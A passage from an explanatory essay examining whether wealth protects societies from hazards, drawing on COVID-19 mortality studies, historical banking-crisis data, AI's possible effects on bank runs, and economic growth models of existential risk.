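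Watson and colleagues estimate that high-income countries had about 14 percent of the world's excess deaths in the COVID-19 pandemic up to December 2021, several times the share that the 1918 figures would suggest. Part of the reason is that the 1918 influenza was unusually deadly to young adults, of whom poor countries have many, while COVID-19 mostly killed the old. A rich country's older population would therefore lower its death toll in a pandemic like that of 1918 and raise it in one like COVID-19.

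Evidence from the much milder influenza pandemic of 2009 is mixed. *The association between socioeconomic status and pandemic influenza*, a review, includes an analysis of 20 countries that found no significant relation between national income and deaths. But *An Ecological Study of the Determinants of Differences in 2009 Pandemic Influenza* (Nikolopoulos, Bagos and colleagues, 2011) compared 30 European countries and found fewer deaths where governments spent more on health.

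### Preparedness scores

In October 2019, a few weeks before the first known cases of COVID-19, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the *Global Health Security Index*. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to an outbreak, their health systems, their compliance with international rules, and political and social conditions that could get in the way. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. Equatorial Guinea was last with 16.2.

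Several researchers compared countries' index scores with their death rates in 2020 and found that countries with higher scores had higher death rates. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, repeated the comparison over time for 20 European countries, whose age structures and death records are fairly similar. In July 2020 the correlation between a country's score and its official death rate was +0.52, so countries rated as better prepared tended to have higher death rates. At the end of 2020 there was no correlation. By July 2021 it was −0.55, and by the end of that year −0.71. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had some of the five lowest death rates in July 2020 and some of the five highest a year later. The virus had spread widely there only after the first wave. Income per head predicted excess mortality as well as the index did.

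Ledesma and colleagues redid the worldwide comparison with income held constant, using deaths in the first 300 days after each country's first reported death, before vaccines were widely available. A country with a 10 percent higher score had about 9 percent more reported deaths. When they replaced reported deaths with estimates of all COVID-19 deaths, it had about 1 percent fewer. When they also standardised for age, it had 10 percent fewer. Countries with higher scores had appeared to do worse because they counted more of their dead and had older populations.

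That last result is only borderline significant, and the estimates of total deaths come from a model by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle. Where records are poor, the toll is the model's estimate. If the model is built on the assumption that weaker health systems miss more deaths, some of the link between preparedness and survival comes from that assumption. Jennifer Nuzzo, one of Ledesma's co-authors, had helped create the index.

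Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, used estimates from the same institute but reached a different conclusion. They analysed infections and the infection fatality ratio separately in 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. After adjusting for age, income, altitude, body weight and other factors, they found no meaningful relation between either outcome and any of twelve measures of preparedness. They also tested hospital beds, health spending and access to care, and none of these was associated with better results.

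The two groups of researchers disagree less than it seems. Because Bollyky and colleagues tested 28 factors at once, they used a much stricter significance threshold for each, 0.18 percent instead of the usual 5 percent. Ledesma and colleagues' finding for deaths would not have met that threshold either. Bollyky and colleagues also covered a longer period and adjusted for more variables. Both sets of results are consistent with a modest benefit from preparedness or with none.

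Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, followed the pandemic for longer. For 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024, they fitted a straight line to deaths in the five years before the pandemic, extended it, and compared actual deaths with it. They measured excess deaths as a percentage of expected deaths, which partly accounts for age differences between countries, because older populations have more expected deaths.

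Emerging economies had higher excess mortality than advanced ones in 2020 and 2021, with the widest gap in 2021, but the two groups were about the same from 2022. In the two worst years, countries with higher preparedness scores had fewer excess deaths, but that relation mostly disappeared when Jang and colleagues analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately. Advanced economies scored 58 on average and emerging ones 47, so across all 59 countries the score largely reflected whether a country was rich or poor.

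On this evidence, preparedness scores add little to what income already predicts. But splitting 59 countries into two groups leaves few in each, so the analysis could easily miss a modest effect. When Ledesma and colleagues divided countries into four income groups, a 10 percent higher score was associated with 9 to 22 percent fewer deaths in each group, although none of the four estimates was statistically significant on its own. Jang and colleagues also had few very poor countries, because those seldom have complete death records. The gap between rich and poor might be larger or smaller in a sample with more of them.

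### Keeping the virus out

An average over a whole pandemic combines the protection a country gets from keeping the virus out or slowing its spread, treating the sick, and developing or buying a vaccine. Wealth contributed very differently to each.

Wealth helped least with keeping total infections down. Bollyky and colleagues estimated that income per head explained about 4 percent of the variation in infection rates, and they could not explain about 60 percent of it. The infection estimates are rough. Afghanistan's, for example, was 988 per 1,000 people, with a range from 507 to 1,111. Still, the failures of several rich countries are clear without a model. Britain had recorded more than 40,000 COVID-19 deaths by 31 July 2020, the day Vietnam recorded its first.

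Vietnam was a lower-middle-income country with a middling preparedness score of 49. It closed its borders early, traced contacts and quarantined large numbers of people. Daily cases mostly stayed in single digits until April 2021. Vietnam, Taiwan and Singapore had all dealt with outbreaks of SARS, a related coronavirus, in 2003, and Taiwan and Singapore also had few infections in 2020. By mid-2021 the death rate in the United States was more than 80 times Taiwan's, according to Goldschmidt. The Asian examples suggest that recent experience of a similar virus protected countries more than extra income did. That experience wasn't essential, though, since Iceland and New Zealand did well without it. Like Taiwan and Singapore, both are islands, which makes their borders easier to close.

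The apparent success of some poorer countries is less convincing. Bollyky and colleagues name Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic as having low preparedness scores but low infection and fatality rates after adjustment. Burundi is one of the poorest countries in the world, and researchers can't be confident about how many people died there.

Trust was the factor most strongly related to infections. Bollyky and colleagues found fewer infections in countries where more people said that most people can be trusted, and to a lesser extent where people trusted their government. They estimate that the world might have had 40 percent fewer infections if every country had reached Denmark's level of trust in other people, and 13 percent fewer if every country had reached its level of trust in government. These figures assume that trust caused the difference. Trust in others tends to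 be lower where incomes are unequal and officials are corrupt, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of inequality and corruption. But the link makes sense, because masks and distancing work only if most people cooperate. Some countries are rich without being very trusting, which may help to explain why wealth made so little difference at this point.

Bollyky and colleagues found no significant relation between measures of government effectiveness or state fragility and infections or fatality. This counts against the idea that state capacity explains why richer countries lose fewer people to disasters. However, the measures rest largely on experts' opinions, and the researchers had already adjusted for income, which tends to rise with state capacity.

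Wealth did make a difference to who caught the virus. In rich countries, antibody tests showed that people over 60 were much less likely to have been infected than younger adults. Levin and colleagues found that in most places in developing countries, old people were infected about as often as everyone else. A retired couple in a German suburb could stay at home and have food delivered, but a grandmother sharing one room with her family in Mumbai could not avoid them. Antibodies were about four times as common in Mumbai's slums as in the rest of the city. Rich countries still had terrible outbreaks in care homes, so their protection of the old was far from complete, but it began in the first wave, without a vaccine or a plan for this particular virus.

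Suppression was hard to keep up without vaccines. Vietnam contained the virus until the more contagious Delta variant spread there in 2021. By September the country had more than 13,000 cases a day, despite one of the strictest lockdowns in the world, and few Vietnamese were fully vaccinated. New Zealand, a richer country, also kept the virus out for most of 2020 and 2021, but it was able to make better use of the time it gained, and most of its adults had been able to get two doses before the virus became widespread.

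### Treating the sick

Infected people in richer countries were more likely to survive than similar people in poorer ones, though this is not visible in the raw figures. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* cites an estimate that the infection fatality ratio was between 0.14 and 0.42 percent in low-income countries and between 0.78 and 1.79 percent in high-income ones. Age accounts for a gap like this. Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues (2020), in *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates*, took fatality rates from countries with good hospitals and adjusted them for the age, sex and existing illnesses of people elsewhere. Their predictions ran from 0.11 percent in western sub-Saharan Africa to 1.07 percent in the rich countries of Asia and the Pacific. They warned that the figures for poorer regions were minimums, because hospitals there were worse.

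Levin and colleagues used antibody surveys and death records from 25 developing countries, covering infections up to February 2021, to estimate the share of infected people who died at each age. A 20-year-old who caught the virus in a developing country was about 2.7 times as likely to die as one in a high-income country. At 60 the risk was double, and at 80 it was only slightly higher. This may be because younger people with severe COVID-19 often survive if they get oxygen and intensive care, while many 80-year-olds die even with the best treatment. Overall, about 0.5 percent of infected people died in developing countries, similar to the figure in rich ones, because younger populations made up for worse care.

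This result also depends on counting deaths properly. In developing countries that certified the cause of most deaths, the median overall fatality ratio was 0.5 percent. In the others it was 0.05 percent, but it rose to 0.6 percent when Levin and colleagues adjusted it with estimates of excess mortality. Zambia's ratio rose from 0.23 to 1.96 percent. The ratios may still be too low in places with a lot of malaria, because malaria antibodies can cause false positives on COVID-19 tests and inflate the estimated number of infections.

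The doubling of risk that Levin and colleagues found is hard to reconcile with Bollyky and colleagues' finding that hospital beds and health spending made no difference to fatality. One reason for the discrepancy is that Bollyky and colleagues had already removed the effect of income, on which a country's health spending heavily depends. Another is that countries may have been short of something other than beds. Oxygen, trained staff and early diagnosis matter as much, and a count of beds includes none of them.

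Jang and colleagues also found that, after they subtracted official COVID-19 deaths, deaths in advanced economies were close to normal, while the median emerging economy had about 10 percent more deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021. They attribute this mainly to disrupted healthcare, which kept heart patients, for example, from getting treatment. But the 10 percent would also include any COVID-19 deaths that a country failed to record. Wealth brings both better care and better records, so only part of the 10 percent reflects a failure to protect people.

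Rich countries also found better treatments. In June 2020, British researchers running a large trial in ordinary hospitals announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades for other illnesses, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Any country could afford the drug, so Britain's hospitals and research system helped poorer countries as well. The trial began within weeks of the first British deaths because Britain already had a general-purpose national network for testing drugs.

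### Vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and on 8 December a patient in England received the first vaccine against it outside a clinical trial. The fastest previous vaccine, against mumps in the 1960s, took about four years to develop. Rich governments had paid for trials and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work, and could afford to lose the money on those that failed.

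Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in the following year, 63 percent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. The estimate based only on official death counts is 14.4 million. Both estimates assume that people would have mixed just as much without vaccines. People would probably have stayed home more out of fear, and governments would have kept restrictions longer, so vaccines may have saved fewer lives than estimated. In that case, part of their benefit was letting people return to work and school.

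Covid-19 vaccines mostly benefited richer countries. By 8 December 2021, 69 percent of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with less than 4 percent in low-income countries. Vaccines prevented about 66 deaths per 10,000 people in high-income countries and fewer than 3 in low-income ones. COVAX, an international scheme for sharing vaccines, had aimed to cover 20 percent of people in poorer countries by the end of 2021. It fell short because richer countries had taken much of the supply, manufacturers broke their contracts, and some doses arrived shortly before they expired. Vaccine hesitancy also slowed vaccination in many countries.

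Watson and colleagues estimate that if low-income countries had reached the 20 percent target, vaccines would have prevented about 82,000 more deaths there, an increase of 45 percent. Reaching the World Health Organization's 40 percent target would have prevented 200,000 more deaths than vaccines actually did. Even then, vaccines would have prevented only about 6 deaths per 10,000 people, less than a tenth of the figure for high-income countries, partly because low-income countries have so few old people. Watson and colleagues assumed that an infected person of a given age was equally likely to die everywhere. Levin and colleagues found that the risk was higher in poorer countries, so missing the targets probably led to more deaths than Watson and colleagues estimated.

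The timing of vaccine deliveries mattered as well as the number of doses. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* models 20 lower-middle-income and low-income countries, which could have avoided more than half of their deaths if they had vaccinated people as fast as selected rich countries did. Even with only the doses they eventually got, they could have avoided between 6 and 50 percent of deaths, depending on the country, if those doses had arrived as early as rich countries began vaccinating.

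COVID-19 vaccines are the clearest case of wealth protecting people from a new hazard after it has appeared. They fit what Wildavsky wrote about AIDS and the biotechnology industry, except that help came in eleven months instead of fifteen years. But the virus was more familiar than HIV had been. Scientists had studied two other coronavirus diseases, SARS since 2003 and MERS since 2012, and already knew which protein a vaccine should target. By 2020, researchers had spent more than thirty years and a great deal of money looking for an HIV vaccine without success. Money produced COVID-19 vaccines quickly partly because scientists had already done much of the research on related viruses.

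Wealth therefore protected people unevenly over time. In the first months it helped many old people avoid infection and improved the odds of those who fell ill, but it did little to stop the virus spreading. Its largest benefit came only in 2021, when the gap between advanced and emerging economies was widest, according to Jang and colleagues. The gap closed from 2022, after vaccines and earlier infections had given most people everywhere some immunity, though many people in poorer countries got theirs by catching the virus first.

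COVID-19 vaccines took eleven months, which was fast enough to save millions of lives because the pandemic came in waves over several years. In the 1918 influenza pandemic, most deaths came within about four months, in the autumn, and a vaccine that took eleven months would have come too late to prevent them. An engineered pathogen, perhaps made with the help of AI, might leave even less time. A rich country would then have to rely on its existing supplies and people's willingness to keep apart to get through the worst of the pandemic, and many rich countries were short of both in the spring of 2020.

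## The historical record of financial crises in rich and poor countries

Banking crises are among the oldest and most familiar economic hazards, yet they have struck rich countries about as often as poor ones. Rich countries also tend to lose more output in these crises. This makes banking crises the hardest case so far for the view that wealth protects societies at least from familiar hazards.

### How a bank run spreads

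A bank's depositors can ask for their money at any time, but the bank has lent most of it to homeowners and firms that will take years to repay. This works as long as only a few depositors want cash on the same day.

Suppose a bank has $100 million in deposits and $8 million of its owners' money. It keeps $10 million in cash and has put the other $98 million into sound loans. After a false rumour, depositors withdraw $40 million. The bank pays out its cash and has to sell loans quickly to raise the other $30 million. Buyers have no time to check the loans and offer 75 cents on the dollar, so the bank has to sell $40 million of loans and loses $10 million. That is more than its owners put in, so the rumour has made a sound bank insolvent. Anyone who expects a run therefore has a reason to withdraw first.

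These hurried sales, known as fire sales, push down the price of similar loans and bonds, which makes every other bank that holds them look weaker. Banks also lend to one another, so when one fails, others lose money. Economists call the spread of trouble from bank to bank, or country to country, contagion. In the terms used for floods, an economy's exposure is the amount of credit in it, and its banks are vulnerable if they have little capital of their own and depend on lenders who can withdraw their money overnight.

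### How often crises strike

In *Banking Crises* (2008), the economists Reinhart and Rogoff dated crises since 1800 in 66 countries that produce about 90 percent of the world's output. They date the start of a crisis to the year when runs lead to the closure, merger or government takeover of at least one financial institution. If there was no run, they use the year when an important institution closes, merges or needs a large rescue and a string of others follow.

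Since 1800, or since independence if that came later, advanced economies have spent 7.2 percent of their years in a banking crisis and emerging economies 8.3 percent. Reinhart and Rogoff call banking crises "an equal opportunity menace". The world's financial centres have had some of the highest numbers of crises, with 15 in France, 13 in the United States and 12 in Britain.

Rich and poor countries have differed more in the time they spent in banking crises in recent decades than over the last two centuries as a whole. From 1945 to 2008, advanced economies spent 7.0 percent of the time in crisis and emerging economies 10.8 percent. Reinhart and Rogoff also think they have missed some early crises in poorer countries, because the international press seldom reported them. But a country with few banks also has few that can fail. Advanced economies had more crises than many poorer countries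 before the Second World War, and crises became more frequent in smaller, poorer economies as their financial markets developed.

Rich countries have been much better at avoiding default on their foreign debts than at avoiding banking crises. France defaulted eight times between 1500 and 1800 and has not done so since. Reinhart and Rogoff say countries can "graduate" from serial default, but almost none has graduated from banking crises. Only Portugal, Austria, the Netherlands and Belgium avoided one between 1945 and 2007, and three of those four were carrying out massive bailouts in 2008.

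### What crises cost

*Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) covers more countries over a shorter period and counts 164 crises between 1970 and 2025, including some borderline cases. An episode counts as a crisis if the banking system was in serious distress and the government responded with at least three of six measures, such as nationalising banks or freezing deposits. Very heavy losses also qualify on their own, so the definition does not automatically exclude crises in countries whose governments were too poor or too weak to respond.

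They measure lost output by extending the pre-crisis growth trend and adding up the shortfall over four years, as a percentage of one year's GDP. The table shows their results beside Reinhart and Rogoff's. The two pairs group countries by income slightly differently.

| Measure | Richer countries | Poorer countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of years in crisis since 1800 | 7.2% | 8.3% | Reinhart and Rogoff |
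| Share of years in crisis since 1945 | 7.0% | 10.8% | Reinhart and Rogoff |
| Median output loss, share of a year's GDP | 31.75% | 10.8% | Laeven and Valencia |
| Median direct cost to the government, share of GDP | 6.7% | 7.5% | Laeven and Valencia |
| Median peak in bad loans, share of all loans | 11% | 30% | Laeven and Valencia |

In a financial crisis, banks in poorer countries end up with a much larger share of bad loans, but the economy as a whole loses less output. Laeven and Valencia suggest that output falls more in rich countries because their financial systems are bigger and do more harm to the rest of the economy when they fail. The median loss over four years is about $15,900 a person in a country with an income of $50,000 a head, and about $540 in one with an income of $5,000. The smaller loss may still do more harm to people who have almost no savings.

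The difference in output losses may also be smaller than it looks. Many of the crises in high-income countries were part of a single event, the global crisis of 2007–09, so they are not independent cases. A credit boom can push output above what an economy can sustain, so a trend drawn through the boom years is too high and makes the loss look larger than it was.

The direct cost to governments leaves out most of the damage to public finances. Reinhart and Rogoff found that in a group of major postwar crises, central government debt rose by an average of 86 percent in real terms within three years, as tax revenue fell and governments spent more to support the economy. Debt rose sharply in rich and poor countries alike, which left their governments with less to spend on the next emergency.

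### Credit and calm

Schularick and Taylor (2012), in *Credit Booms Gone Bust*, studied 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2008. In a typical year, a country's chance of a banking crisis was slightly under 4 percent. When bank lending, adjusted for inflation, had grown about 7 percentage points a year faster than usual over the previous five years, that chance rose by 2.8 percentage points, to between 6 and 7 percent.

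A boom is a useful warning sign but a weak predictor, since most years that follow one pass without a crisis. The model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen crisis year than to a randomly chosen year without a crisis about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the model used only data available beforehand to estimate the risk for years after 1983, the figure was about 65 percent.

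Credit grew roughly in line with the economy from the 1890s until the 1920s, collapsed in the 1930s, and grew much faster than GDP after 1945. By about 1970 it had passed its prewar size relative to GDP, and the ratio kept rising. As a country gets richer, its households take out mortgages, its firms borrow to expand, and its banks find new ways to fund the loans. This can help growth, but it exposes more of the economy to bank failures.

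Crises were almost unknown in these 14 countries between 1945 and 1971. After 1971, each country had on average about a 4 percent chance of a crisis each year. The countries became richer in both periods, so income cannot explain the change. Reinhart and Rogoff attribute the calm partly to strong growth but perhaps more to tight controls on domestic finance and on moving money abroad, which governments later loosened. Reinhart and Graciela Kaminsky examined 26 later crises and found that in 18 of them the country had liberalised its financial sector within the previous five years.

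Calm periods also encourage people to take risks. A banker who has never seen house prices fall will lend more against a house, and a regulator who has never seen a run may not object. This resembles the levee effect, in which people build on a flood plain because it has stayed dry. Reinhart and Rogoff describe a "this time is different" syndrome, in which people decide that new conditions have made the old lessons irrelevant. It helps to explain why two centuries of experience with bank failures have given so little protection.

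### The crisis of 2008

In the years before 2008, the new condition was *securitisation*. Banks bundled thousands of mortgages and sold investors claims on the repayments. They divided the claims into layers. The lowest layer took the first losses, and the top layer lost money only if very many borrowers defaulted. Rating agencies judged the top layers to be almost as safe as government bonds.

Suppose a bundle holds 100 mortgages, each with a 5 percent chance of default, and the top layer loses money only if more than 20 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of this is less than one in ten million. Suppose instead that house prices have a one-in-twenty chance of falling nationwide, and that each mortgage has a 25 percent chance of default if they fall and a 4 percent chance if they don't. The average default rate is still about 5 percent, but the top layer now has roughly a 4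 percent chance of losing money. The two cases look alike in data from years of rising prices, because few borrowers default in either. American house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide since the 1930s.

The securities spread American mortgage losses abroad. Reinhart and Rogoff note that German and Japanese banks had bought them because their own property markets offered poor returns, and that institutions as far away as Kazakhstan had bought them too. Several other rich countries, including Britain, Spain and Ireland, had their own housing bubbles, so contagion explains only part of the crisis.

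The run began outside deposit banking. Investment banks and funds had been financing long-term securities with loans that lenders could refuse to renew the next morning, and these lenders had no government insurance. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, a large American money-market fund that held its debt could no longer repay investors in full. Within days, investors pulled hundreds of billions of dollars out of similar funds, until the US Treasury guaranteed them.

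The 2008 crisis was in one sense a familiar hazard, a bank run after a property boom. But the combination of instruments was new, and regulators had designed their defences for ordinary deposits. Schularick and Taylor found some evidence of the same shift in earlier data. After 1945, bank loans fell less in crises than they had before the war, but total bank assets, which depend more on uninsured borrowing than loans do, fell more.

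The 2008 crisis started in the world's richest economy and hit other rich countries hardest, which fits Beck's view that wealth produces new hazards. Laeven and Valencia note that it involved more high-income countries than earlier waves of crises. Poorer countries lost export sales, but most of them owned few of the mortgage-backed securities involved.

### The case for rich countries' defences

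Someone who thinks wealth protects societies can answer that a financial crisis in a rich country costs money but kills few people. Between 1930 and 1933, thousands of American banks failed and many families lost their savings. The United States introduced federal deposit insurance in response, and no insured depositor lost money in 2008. Where they exist, unemployment benefits and public health care help people who lose their jobs keep their homes and get medical treatment.

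The evidence on deaths is thin because none of these three sets of researchers counted them. In many rich countries suicides rose after 2008, but overall death rates kept falling, partly because people drive less in a recession. People in poorer countries can lose less income before they go without necessities. During Peru's economic collapse in the late 1980s, infant mortality rose, although hyperinflation and political violence also played a part. Wealth therefore seems likely to reduce deaths in financial crises, even though it does not prevent the crises.

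Counts of immediate deaths can miss a crisis's largest effects. The German banking crisis of 1931 deepened the unemployment that helped bring the Nazis to power.

Defences have not made crises mild, either. Schularick and Taylor estimate that output was 7.9 percent below trend five years after a postwar crisis, compared with 4.1 percent after a prewar one, or 1.8 percent excluding the 1930s. Postwar losses were larger even though central banks had learned to lend freely in a crisis and to prevent the collapse in the money supply that made the Depression so deep. Schularick and Taylor suggest that finance had grown so large that the same policies had to contain a bigger shock, and that losses would have been greater without them. But they also think the expectation of a rescue may have encouraged banks to borrow more.

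More recent experience is encouraging. After 2008, regulators required banks to hold more capital and more assets they could sell quickly. In 2020 the pandemic shut down much of the world economy, and no wave of banking crises followed. Laeven and Valencia credit the stronger banks along with very large government support, so the reforms have not yet faced a severe shock without that help. Since 2020 they have added 13 crises to their list, most of which began before that year. None was in Western Europe or North America, and many followed the fall in oil prices that began in 2014.

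### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology start-ups, had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 90 percent of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, nearly a quarter of its deposits. In the run that brought down Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, customers withdrew about $17 billion over ten days in September 2008.

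Laeven and Valencia attribute the speed of the run on Silicon Valley Bank partly to online withdrawals and partly to the bank's large, uninsured depositors. Many of its start-up customers shared the same investors and heard the same advice. Customers had asked to withdraw about $100 billion on the day regulators closed the bank. Signature Bank, in New York, then lost about a fifth of its deposits within two days.

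The speed of a run matters because a central bank needs time to value what a troubled bank can offer as security for a loan. If a bank has cash for 20 percent of its deposits, officials have ten days to act when withdrawals are 2 percent a day, but less than one day when they are 25 percent.

American regulators still contained the damage over one weekend by guaranteeing all deposits at the two banks, including the uninsured ones, while the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, offered other banks loans on generous terms. First Republic, a third bank, failed in May, and JPMorgan Chase bought it. The three banks held about 2 percent of American deposits, and Laeven and Valencia do not count the episode as a systemic crisis. They think early intervention stopped the runs from spreading, which is plausible, though nobody can know what would have happened otherwise.

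Switzerland came close to a crisis in March 2023, when its second-largest bank, Credit Suisse, failed. The Swiss National Bank's emergency lending reached 4.5 percent of the banking system's liabilities, just under the 5 percent that Laeven and Valencia treat as extensive.

Wealth and experience protected people during the bank runs of March 2023 because the necessary institutions and legal powers already existed. The runs were faster than earlier ones, but the hazard was familiar, so officials knew what to do. If they had needed to design deposit insurance that weekend, the outcome would probably have been much worse.

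### AI in financial markets

AI could make runs even faster and lead more investors to sell at the same time. So far, official bodies have mostly published warnings about this and little observed evidence.

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, described several such dangers in a November 2026 speech, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. Traders may come to rely on a few models trained on overlapping data, and AI agents might move deposits faster than banks could respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered the same month how agents at different firms could amplify market swings by reacting to similar information.

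Shared models carry the same danger as the bundled mortgages. If a hundred funds make independent mistakes, the mistakes mostly cancel out, but funds that all use the same model make the same mistake together. Each fund may still look well run to its own managers.

There are fewer observations of AI's effects on financial stability. Banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management, according to European Central Bank research described in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87 percent of contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a risk to the financial system. That figure measures opinion and covers several worries, including cyberattacks and a stock-market fall if AI companies' earnings disappoint.

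A fall in AI shares would be an older kind of hazard, since investors have often borrowed heavily to bet on a new technology. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that the share prices of AI-related firms depend on very ambitious earnings forecasts, that these firms are taking on more debt, and that circular financing makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is. This danger would exist even if no bank or fund used AI.

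Regulators could be missing changes in how markets behave. According to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, told the G20 in October 2025 that those authorities were at an "early stage" in monitoring AI. It also said that market correlations were among the risks that scarce data made especially hard to track. The lack of evidence that AI has made investors trade more alike is therefore only weak evidence that it hasn't. In June 2026 the board published draft guidance for financial firms, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, but it cannot require firms to follow it.

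Older kinds of automated trading have contributed to sudden market falls through correlated selling. In October 1987 many American investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy in which computers recommended selling as prices fell. The sales pushed prices down further, which led to more sales, and the Dow Jones index lost 22.6 percent in one day. In May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, with high-speed trading programs contributing to the fall. Neither event set off a banking crisis. Reinhart and Rogoff suggest that pure stock-market crashes pass more quickly than banking crises because they do not involve the slow fall of house prices.

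Exchanges introduced automatic trading halts after the 1987 stock market crash, and regulators extended them after the 2010 flash crash, so people learned from failures they could survive. Deposits have no comparable safeguard. Stopping withdrawals from a bank freezes its customers' money, which governments do only in desperate situations, as in Cyprus in 2013 and Lebanon in 2019. If AI agents began emptying many banks within an hour, officials might have to choose between freezing withdrawals and guaranteeing every deposit before they knew which banks were sound.

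## Growth models in which richer societies buy more safety

Economists who study existential catastrophe rely on mathematical models, because no society has records of a hazard that destroyed it. They make assumptions about how technology creates danger, how money reduces it and how much people value their future, then work out what a sensible society would do as it grew richer. In the most hopeful of these models, danger rises for a while and then falls, because people who already live well would rather buy safety than more consumption. This result depends on the assumptions, and none of the models uses observations of a novel hazard.

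The mechanism in the growth models also differs from the resilience that Wildavsky had in mind. In these models somebody foresees the danger exactly, and wealth makes society willing to pay to prevent it, which he would have called anticipation.

### Why safety can be a luxury

An extra $1,000 a year makes a huge difference to someone who lives on $2,000 and very little to someone who lives on $200,000. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, where utility means the good that people get from what they consume. It is a large part of why richer people will give up more for safety.

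Economists measure people's willingness to pay for safety with the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of death by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use values of roughly this size to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

How fast the value rises with income depends on how steeply marginal utility falls. Most of the models use this formula for utility:

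u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

C is consumption, measured so that life is no better than death at C = 1, and γ (gamma) is the curvature. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1 and a quarter as much if γ is 2. The formula becomes the logarithm of C when γ is 1. The table shows how many years of their current consumption people would give for one more year of life.

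| Consumption | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 6 |
| 64 | 1.75 | 4.2 | 14 |

When γ is 1.5, a sixteenfold rise in consumption multiplies the value of a year of life by seven if measured in years of consumption, and by 112 if measured in money. Safety is then a luxury, meaning that people spend a growing share of their income on it as they get richer. When γ is 0.5, a year of life is worth at most two years of consumption, however rich people become.

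Evidence from real choices is less clear. In this formula the value of life always rises by a larger percentage than consumption, but some studies of the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs find that it rises by a smaller percentage. Those studies also concern ordinary deaths at work, which employers and workers know a good deal about.

The economist Charles Jones applied the idea to growth in *Life and Growth* (2016). In his model, researchers can look for ideas that raise consumption or ideas that save lives. If the marginal utility of consumption falls fast enough, society moves researchers towards saving lives as it gets richer, and accepts slower growth. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes this as a "pivot to safety" that is consistent with data.

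### A planner who can trade consumption for safety

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner extended this reasoning to the survival of civilisation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, imagine a single planner who decides how much of what technology makes possible people should consume. Their 2024 draft has two main equations:

C = A × x

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which is also the most that society could consume. The planner chooses x, the share of A that people consume, and gives up the rest for safety. The sacrifice can pay for a pandemic warning system, or it can result from banning a profitable but dangerous process. The hazard rate, δ, is the annual probability of an existential catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The constant δ̄ sets its overall size, α measures how strongly technology raises it, and β measures how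 strongly sacrifices lower it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner set α at 1 and β at 2 for their simulation. Suppose technology doubles what society could consume. If people consume the whole gain, the hazard rate doubles. If they keep consumption the same and spend the whole gain on safety, x falls to one half and the hazard rate becomes 2 × (1/2)², or half its old level. If they consume 41 percent more and spend the rest on safety, the hazard rate doesn't change.

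This choice exists only because β is larger than α. Otherwise, even putting every gain into safety would not lower the hazard rate. Catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner also count as the end of civilisation.

### Why danger rises before it falls

The planner has to weigh the pleasure of consuming a little more now against a slightly larger chance of losing everything that comes later. It is worth giving up consumption until the two sides of this equation balance:

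C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v

The left side is the utility of a small proportional increase in consumption. The right side is the damage from the extra danger. Here v, the value of the future, is all the utility that civilisation can expect, discounted for time and for the chance that it does not survive. If the left side is larger even when people consume everything, the planner gives up no consumption for safety.

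The simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2 percent a year, the planner discounts the future at 2 percent a year, and γ is 1.5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose δ̄ so that the hazard rate after 75 years, roughly the present, would be about 0.1 percent a year, a figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in a review of climate change.

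In the simulated present, 1 percent of consumption is worth about 0.0033 units of utility a year. Spending it on safety would cut the hazard rate by about 2 percent, or 0.00002 a year. With these parameters the future can never be worth more than 100 units, so the extra safety is worth at most about 0.002 units a year, less than the consumption given up. The planner therefore spends nothing on safety, even though the danger is growing by 2 percent a year.

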